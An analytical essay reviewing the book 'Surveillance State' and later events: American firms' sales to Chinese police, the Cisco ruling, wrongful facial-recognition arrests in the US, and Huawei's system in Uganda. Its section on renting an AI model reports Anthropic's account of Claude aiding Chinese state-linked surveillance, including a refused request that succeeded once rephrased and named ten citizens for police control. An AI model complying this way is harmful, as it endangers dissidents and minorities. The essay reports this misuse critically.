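Individual chips are even harder to control. While Lin was writing about new US limits on an Nvidia chip in 2022, she searched for it on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and found several sellers offering versions of it. A Chinese surveillance company can also buy chips through a middleman in another country. Lin thinks the US should put more resources into enforcement and persuade its allies to adopt the same rules.

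In October 2022, a month after the book came out, the US barred American companies from selling high-end chips to China. A countrywide ban avoids the need to identify each buyer, but Lynch pointed out that this one did nothing about investors. The government has since loosened its controls, agreeing in 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Twenty former US officials and security experts objected that Chinese military and intelligence services would get the chips no matter who bought them. Nvidia told Kang that it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance and did not work with Chinese police.

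### What the companies knew

The companies usually say in their defence, with some justification, that their products have many uses and they can't tell who the final customer is. Kaiser Kuo told Lin that all deep learning runs on chips like Nvidia's, and that a hard drive might store surveillance video or something innocuous. Lin agreed that enforcement is difficult, but called the companies' answer "a bit of a cop-out". She said supply chains are opaque, but a company can try to see further into them.

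A better reply, from her own research, is that many American companies were marketing their chips directly to Chinese police. Kang found the same in other companies' sales material. IBM, Dell, Cisco and Seagate used the Party's own phrases, such as "stability maintenance", "key persons" and "abnormal gatherings", so they knew who their customers were. In 2022 Seagate advertised drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that would help police "control key persons".

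Chin and Lin compare these companies with IBM in Nazi Germany. Drawing on the journalist Edwin Black, they describe how the Nazis leased hundreds of IBM machines that sorted punched cards, each recording one person's traits. The machines helped the Nazis identify Jews and later schedule trains to the concentration camps. IBM executives in New York worked through a German subsidiary and shielded themselves from the details. Chin and Lin argue that this set an American pattern of profiting from deliberate ignorance.

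The comparison is a useful warning about not asking questions, but it's a poor fit for a company whose drives reach the police through several resellers. IBM, by contrast, leased its machines to the regime and adapted them to each new task. Lynch found the book's chapter on American companies unpersuasive. She wrote that most of its examples come from the early 2000s and that selling hardware doesn't make a company the co-creator of a surveillance state. IBM promoted "smart cities" to Chinese officials in 2009, and a Chinese company took up the idea and built a data platform that police later used against Uyghurs. Lynch asked whether IBM should be responsible for that, and if so, how.

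Two years after she wrote this in 2023, Kang's investigation connected IBM much more closely to the police. The Independent explains that it began with leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. The freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained this material. The reporters also used classified government blueprints, more than 4,000 procurement notices and interviews with over 100 people.

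The blueprints show that in 2009 IBM was working with Huadi on the second phase of Golden Shield. One of Huadi's stated aims was to "consolidate Communist Party rule". In a pamphlet that August, IBM mentioned the deadly riots in Xinjiang a month earlier and promised Chinese officials technology to "ensure urban safety and stability".

IBM also licensed Landasoft to sell Chinese police i2, a program for analysing data in investigations. Landasoft later made its own version, which a project manager described in an email as "developed based on i2". This version powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang. Chin had told CBS News that the platform was modelled on American military systems, and Kang's evidence also links it to a commercial American product.

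IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, before Landasoft signed its 2015 contracts with Xinjiang police, and that it has no record of any i2 sale to them. It says it has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and calls any earlier dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". The leaked evidence indicates that IBM didn't build the Xinjiang platform, but that Landasoft, which IBM had chosen to sell its software to the police, built much of it.

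Kang concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The evidence for "built" is very strong. Engineers who worked in Xinjiang said American software was irreplaceable because it performed better and was compatible with what the police already had. It is harder to establish that American companies designed the system, since Kang doesn't separate IBM's part in the blueprints from Huadi's. American sales slowed considerably from 2019, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the equipment. But in 2025 Chinese police were still buying systems with Nvidia and Intel chips and paying for maintenance on older American machines.

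### The Cisco case

Most of these sales may well have been legal. The US banned exports of military and police gear to China after the Tiananmen killings, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Party banned in 1999, sued Cisco in an American court.

According to the legal archive Oyez, the plaintiffs alleged that Cisco, working from its California headquarters, had developed software and hardware for Golden Shield and trained Chinese security officers. They said police then used the system to find Falun Gong members, and detained and tortured them. Kang reviewed a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco disputes the allegations and says such lawsuits would punish companies for legally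 exporting off-the-shelf goods.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the case to go ahead, but a divided Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026. According to *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the justices ruled out both of the laws that such plaintiffs had relied on. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law, but the court held that judges cannot create new kinds of claim under it. The court also held that the second law, which concerns torture, does not cover those who merely aid and abet.

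Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett saying the court would "close the door" that a 2004 decision had left open. The court did not decide whether Cisco had helped the police persecute anyone. The majority suggested that "the political branches or other international actors" might provide redress, a line that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* quotes critically. For now, the ruling leaves responsibility mostly with Congress, export officials and the companies.

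### Renting an AI model

Chinese security agencies can now use American technology without importing anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four cases that year in which people in China used the company's AI model Claude for surveillance. The company believes they were working for the state or aligned with it.

One user, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur military units there. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The user also had Claude sort through messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and profile people who might be vulnerable, including those with relatives still in Xinjiang. In another case, a single operator did the work of a team of analysts, compiling files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan exiles and Falun Gong members.

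Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It has low confidence that the user in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security, and medium confidence that another operation was the work of a government contractor. OpenAI has also reported such use. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that the company had earlier caught a person associated with Chinese law enforcement using ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

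Seagate can't see what police store on its hard drives or take them back after the sale, whereas Anthropic could examine how people were using Claude, and banned the accounts. Ignorance is therefore a much weaker excuse for an AI company, though the company may still not catch misuse in time. Claude refused to produce one weekly "stability maintenance" report, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened.

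## What does the book warn democracies about, and what has happened since?

Chin and Lin warn that police in democracies already use many of the same tools as police in China, that Chinese exports are making it more acceptable for governments to use those tools however they like, and that democracies have no clear idea of their own about what the tools are for. They said most of this in 2022 and 2023. Later events can be used to test each warning, though neither Chin nor Lin proposed these tests.

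### The sock case

The book's main American case, which Chin reported, began in February 2018, when someone stole socks from a T.J. Maxx store in New York and supposedly brandished a box cutter at a security guard. Police arrested a man months later. Because there was no forensic evidence, his public defender, Kaitlin Jackson of the Bronx Defenders, couldn't see how they had found him. In New York Magazine's *There Will Be No Turning Back on Facial Recognition*, she says she found out only by phoning the prosecutor and asking.

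The police had told the store's security staff that they would run its video through facial recognition. They then texted the guard a single photo and asked if this was the man. He said it was. Jackson calls this the most suggestive procedure imaginable, because the guard knew a computer had already picked the face. She says the police then presented the arrest as the result of an eyewitness identification and tried to hide the software's role.

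Gizmodo describes how the case ended, drawing on a report by Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school. It doesn't name Jackson, but the details match. When the theft took place, the man had signed in at a hospital for the birth of his child, and the police never checked. He spent six months in jail, then pleaded guilty, though he maintains his innocence.

The software produced only a "possible match". The guard's reply turned it into evidence that a jury would probably have taken seriously. A defence lawyer can't challenge a search she doesn't know about. Garvie argues that the algorithms have improved over 20 years but the people running the searches have not, and that prosecutors should have to tell defendants about the searches. Garvie (2023) describes similar failures elsewhere. In one, a detective only compared the suspect's photo with a man's mugshot. In another, detectives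 showed a set of photos to someone who had seen the crime only on video, and she picked the wrong man.

Chin told The China Project that police like facial recognition partly because it relieves them of responsibility. Kaiser Kuo suggested that the same thing might appeal to the Chinese public, who have little faith in judges. Chin thought the suggestion had merit. People in China often see an algorithm as fair and incorruptible, he said, but they are often wrong.

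Friedemann, in *Book review of “Surveillance State”*, quotes the book's figure that police could search the faces of at least 117 million American adults, more than half the total, by the middle of 2016. Many of the photos came from driving licences. The book also says that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the New York police planned 3,000 cameras and 100 number-plate readers for Lower Manhattan. They presented the plan to the public as counterterrorism, but soon relied on such systems for ordinary crime. Chin and Lin write that Chinese police like to show off their new tools, while American departments tend to hide theirs.

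### People with nothing to hide

On his way home from reporting in the United States, Chin stood behind an American couple in a security queue at JFK airport. The woman said the stories she had read about Chinese surveillance sounded crazy. Her husband replied that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to worry about, which Chin and Lin had also heard all over China.

In Gaslit Nation's *Chinese Surveillance*, Chin says these systems make life easier for people who behave as those running the systems want. A law-abiding resident of a rich Chinese city can scan her face to ride the bus. But if the government knocks down her flat for a new road and underpays her, she may start to protest, and the government will then use the same cameras to look for her.

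Lin gave the example of Henan province, where local officials in 2022 tried to stop a protest outside a bank by turning expected protesters' Covid health codes red. The protesters were taken away at the railway station and quarantined for two weeks. Singapore, where Lin lives, had a milder case. People there had to scan their phones to enter shopping centres, supposedly for public health only, but the police used the data in a murder investigation. This came out when an opposition politician asked about it in parliament.

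Chin's example for Americans is abortion. He told The China Project in 2022 that police in states with a ban could ask Google who had searched for abortions or visited clinics, or could buy the data from brokers. In March 2023 he told Democracy Paradox that police were already making such requests, though he named no case. He added that if the US passed strict gun laws, police could look for illegal buyers in the same way. The two examples make his argument harder to dismiss as partisan, because either side could have its own behaviour outlawed after the data had been collected.

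A Texas case from May 2025 fits his warning, except that the police used number-plate cameras instead of search or phone data. The news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office looking for a woman who had had an abortion had searched more than 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later obtained records showing that his deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her.

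### Courts, reporters and immigration agents

Chin told Selinger in 2022 that the United States, unlike China, has safeguards against abuse, including courts and independent media. He said the main reason for Americans to study China is to see what happens if they let those safeguards deteriorate. Two years earlier, he would have said the US could never follow China's path, but by 2022 he thought some form of "techno-authoritarianism" was possible there.

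The courts' record since then has been mixed. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, partly because of a facial recognition match. She was eight months pregnant and getting children ready for school. She spent 10 hours in jail before the police admitted they had the wrong woman. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the judge called her arrest troubling "for many reasons" but dismissed her lawsuit. Detroit changed how it uses the technology because of her case and one other.

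When the New York police department's own software failed to identify a suspect in a protest case, a fire marshal searched for him with Clearview AI, a service that matches faces against billions of photos copied from websites. Police policy didn't allow detectives to use Clearview, but the marshal gave them the results, along with altered images and driving-licence records. Legal Aid Society (2025) says that prosecutors failed to disclose any of this and the judge dismissed the case. The society then had to sue the fire department, which had gone months without answering a request for its records.

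New York's police were still making the older kind of mistake seven years after the sock theft. S.T.O.P. (2025), a group that wants the city to ban facial recognition, describes the arrest of Trevis Williams for flashing a woman in Union Square. Williams was 8 inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn when the flashing happened. He spent several nights in jail. *The New York Times* investigated how the arrest came about.

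The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* lists ten states where police are publicly known to have made wrongful arrests after relying on facial recognition. There may well be other states, since police often don't disclose that they used it. Chin's safeguards exist, but they mostly take effect after someone has been jailed, and only if a lawyer or reporter finds out about the facial recognition search.

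Immigration enforcement is growing faster. By the time the book came out, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could already search 5 billion number-plate records from private businesses and another 1.5 billion from police agencies. Together with a large commercial database, these let it monitor about 500,000 people a month, most of them Hispanic. According to *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology* (Hendrix, 2026), ICE's parent department reported more than 200 uses of AI in January 2026, running or in development, almost 40 percent more than the previous July. ICE had added 24, including tools to review social media and to confirm people's identities by their faces. At least 23 of the listed uses involve facial recognition or other biometrics. The inventory shows where the department is putting its effort, but not how often agents use a tool or how often it is wrong.

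The US government has also begun to pool its data. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate "information silos" that kept them from sharing data, and the next month the IRS agreed to give ICE some immigrants' addresses. This brings the US a little closer to China, where the Communist Party has a claim on nearly all data, though the two countries still differ greatly.

### Uganda

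Chin uses Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni has been president since 1986, as his example of the export trade. Around 2015 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei gave Museveni a few surveillance cameras, which Chin thinks were meant to make him want more. A year or two later Museveni began to feel threatened by Bobi Wine, a charismatic singer who had become an opposition leader, and told his security chief to find a system that would give him more political control.

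Huawei had a rival for the contract, the Canadian company Genetec. But the Chinese ambassador helped Huawei sell the system and arranged for Ugandan police to visit China. They went to Huawei's headquarters and to the Ministry of Public Security, where officials showed them how Chinese police use the equipment. Uganda signed soon afterwards. According to China Leadership Monitor, the system cost $126 million, and Huawei stationed employees at police headquarters in case anything went wrong.

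Chin told Made in China Journal that Huawei employees also helped the security forces break into the encrypted messages of a top opposition leader. Huawei has denied this. When protests broke out before the 2021 election, the security forces used facial recognition and number-plate readers to find people the cameras had filmed. The book reports that, by the police's own count, 45 people had been killed and 836 arrested after a week. Museveni won the election.

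Chin believes the system helped keep Museveni in power, though he admits the Ugandans used it much more messily than Chinese police would. It is hard to say how much it helped, because Museveni had been winning elections for decades, amid allegations of fraud, and his forces had already bought spyware from an Israeli company. Chin says nothing in the Chinese equipment made it better for suppressing an opposition. Huawei's bid stood out because it came with the lesson in Beijing.

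### What Beijing wants

Chin cites Sheena Greitens, a scholar at the University of Texas, who found that by 2020 at least 80 countries had imported Chinese state surveillance systems. The buyers ranged from authoritarian governments to local police in France and Germany. Huawei claimed in 2019 that it had safe city systems in 700 cities across more than 100 countries, but Chin told The Diplomat that he and Lin couldn't verify such company claims.

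Counting the countries that use Chinese surveillance systems gives one German police station the same weight as all of Uganda, so the count measures how widely Chinese companies sell, not how much control their customers gain. The book also mentions scholars who found that the systems generally failed to reduce crime but were associated with a significant increase in human rights abuses. That association is worrying, but governments already planning a crackdown may simply be more likely to buy the systems.

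Chin doesn't think China wants to remake other countries in its own image. Few governments could copy the Chinese system anyway, because it requires a lot of money, a large and competent bureaucracy, and well-organised records on every adult. He compares Beijing's position to its argument for "internet sovereignty", which is that any government should be free to censor the internet, not that every government must. He told CBS News that China wants to upset a Western-led order in which states are supposed to restrain themselves and protect individual rights. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss calls this making the world safe for autocracy, a phrase the book borrows.

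When Kuo asked them both about Weiss's idea, Lin was more cautious and said she didn't have the answer. She gave a mostly commercial explanation, which was that demand for cameras in China will peak at some point and companies such as Hikvision and Dahua will need foreign customers. Each sale abroad also gives state media a story about Chinese technology conquering the world, which helps the Party justify the system to its own citizens.

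The two explanations are compatible, and the Ugandan sale fits both. But at least one fact counts against the view that Beijing isn't promoting its model. In November 2020, when China had Covid under control and the West did not, Xi Jinping proposed to the G20 that other countries adopt Chinese-style digital health certificates.

Chin and Lin also place less of the blame on China than the word "export" might suggest. A Canadian company wanted the Ugandan contract too, and in 2020 India's police used facial recognition from a local start-up to identify people in Delhi protesting against a new citizenship law. Governments can get these tools from many suppliers, although China has made them much cheaper and often arranges loans to pay for them.

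### Two remedies

Chin told CBS News that China has a simple message: these technologies make people safer and improve their lives, and governments should use them however they want. Democracies have no equally clear reply. He thinks the US is especially confused, because Americans believe they love privacy but dislike regulation, and Silicon Valley has long argued that innovation depends on the free flow of data. In her Commonweal review, Lynch agreed that the US needs an alternative based on its values, but doubted it would produce one while so divided.

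Chin wants Americans to talk about the problem and then legislate. He pointed out in 2023 that the US had no general privacy law, only a constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. He advised listeners of Gaslit Nation to use encrypted chats for sensitive conversations, because this would at least make them more of a nuisance to track. But he said only legislation could solve the problem. While promoting the book, he was surprised by how little some people seemed to care.

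Lin told The China Project that countries should agree on a global standard for technologies such as AI cameras, and that China should help set it. She thinks China wants to be a responsible power, and that it has gone so far in its own direction partly because no accepted rules stopped it from experimenting. Kuo replied that he wasn't optimistic, because the two countries that lead the world in disruptive technologies were also the two communicating least.

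Lin's proposal has a deeper problem. If Chin is right that Beijing wants every government to be free to use surveillance as it sees fit, China would enter any talks opposed to the limits Lin has in mind. The most likely result would be a standard that binds companies and exempts the state, much like China's own privacy law. In Lin's favour, Chin thinks outside pressure does have some effect on Beijing. He believes the attention on Xinjiang contributed to the release of some detainees from 2019 onward, though he admits nobody can know what would have happened without it.

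By August 2023 Lin was giving more modest and probably more useful advice. She told Gaslit Nation that people who see new cameras should ask why they are there, how long the police keep the footage and what rights they have. She said that ideally an agency independent of the police would check every year what the systems were doing and whether they worked. Such an agency might have caught the use of a single photo in the sock case.

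The European Union has gone furthest towards a democratic answer. In 2022 Chin said its draft AI law might ban real-time surveillance outright. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is narrower. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The Act doesn't cover national security.

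The Act's ban also applies only to live searches. The New York detectives searched recorded video, which the Act regulates less strictly. But it does forbid building a face database by copying photos indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did.

Broad bipartisan privacy bills stalled in the US House of Representatives in 2022 and 2024. Even if Congress passed one, it might not do what Chin hopes. Limiting what companies collect and sell would leave less data for the police to buy or request, but it wouldn't stop them from searching driving-licence photos or records from their own number-plate cameras unless Congress also wrote rules for the police.
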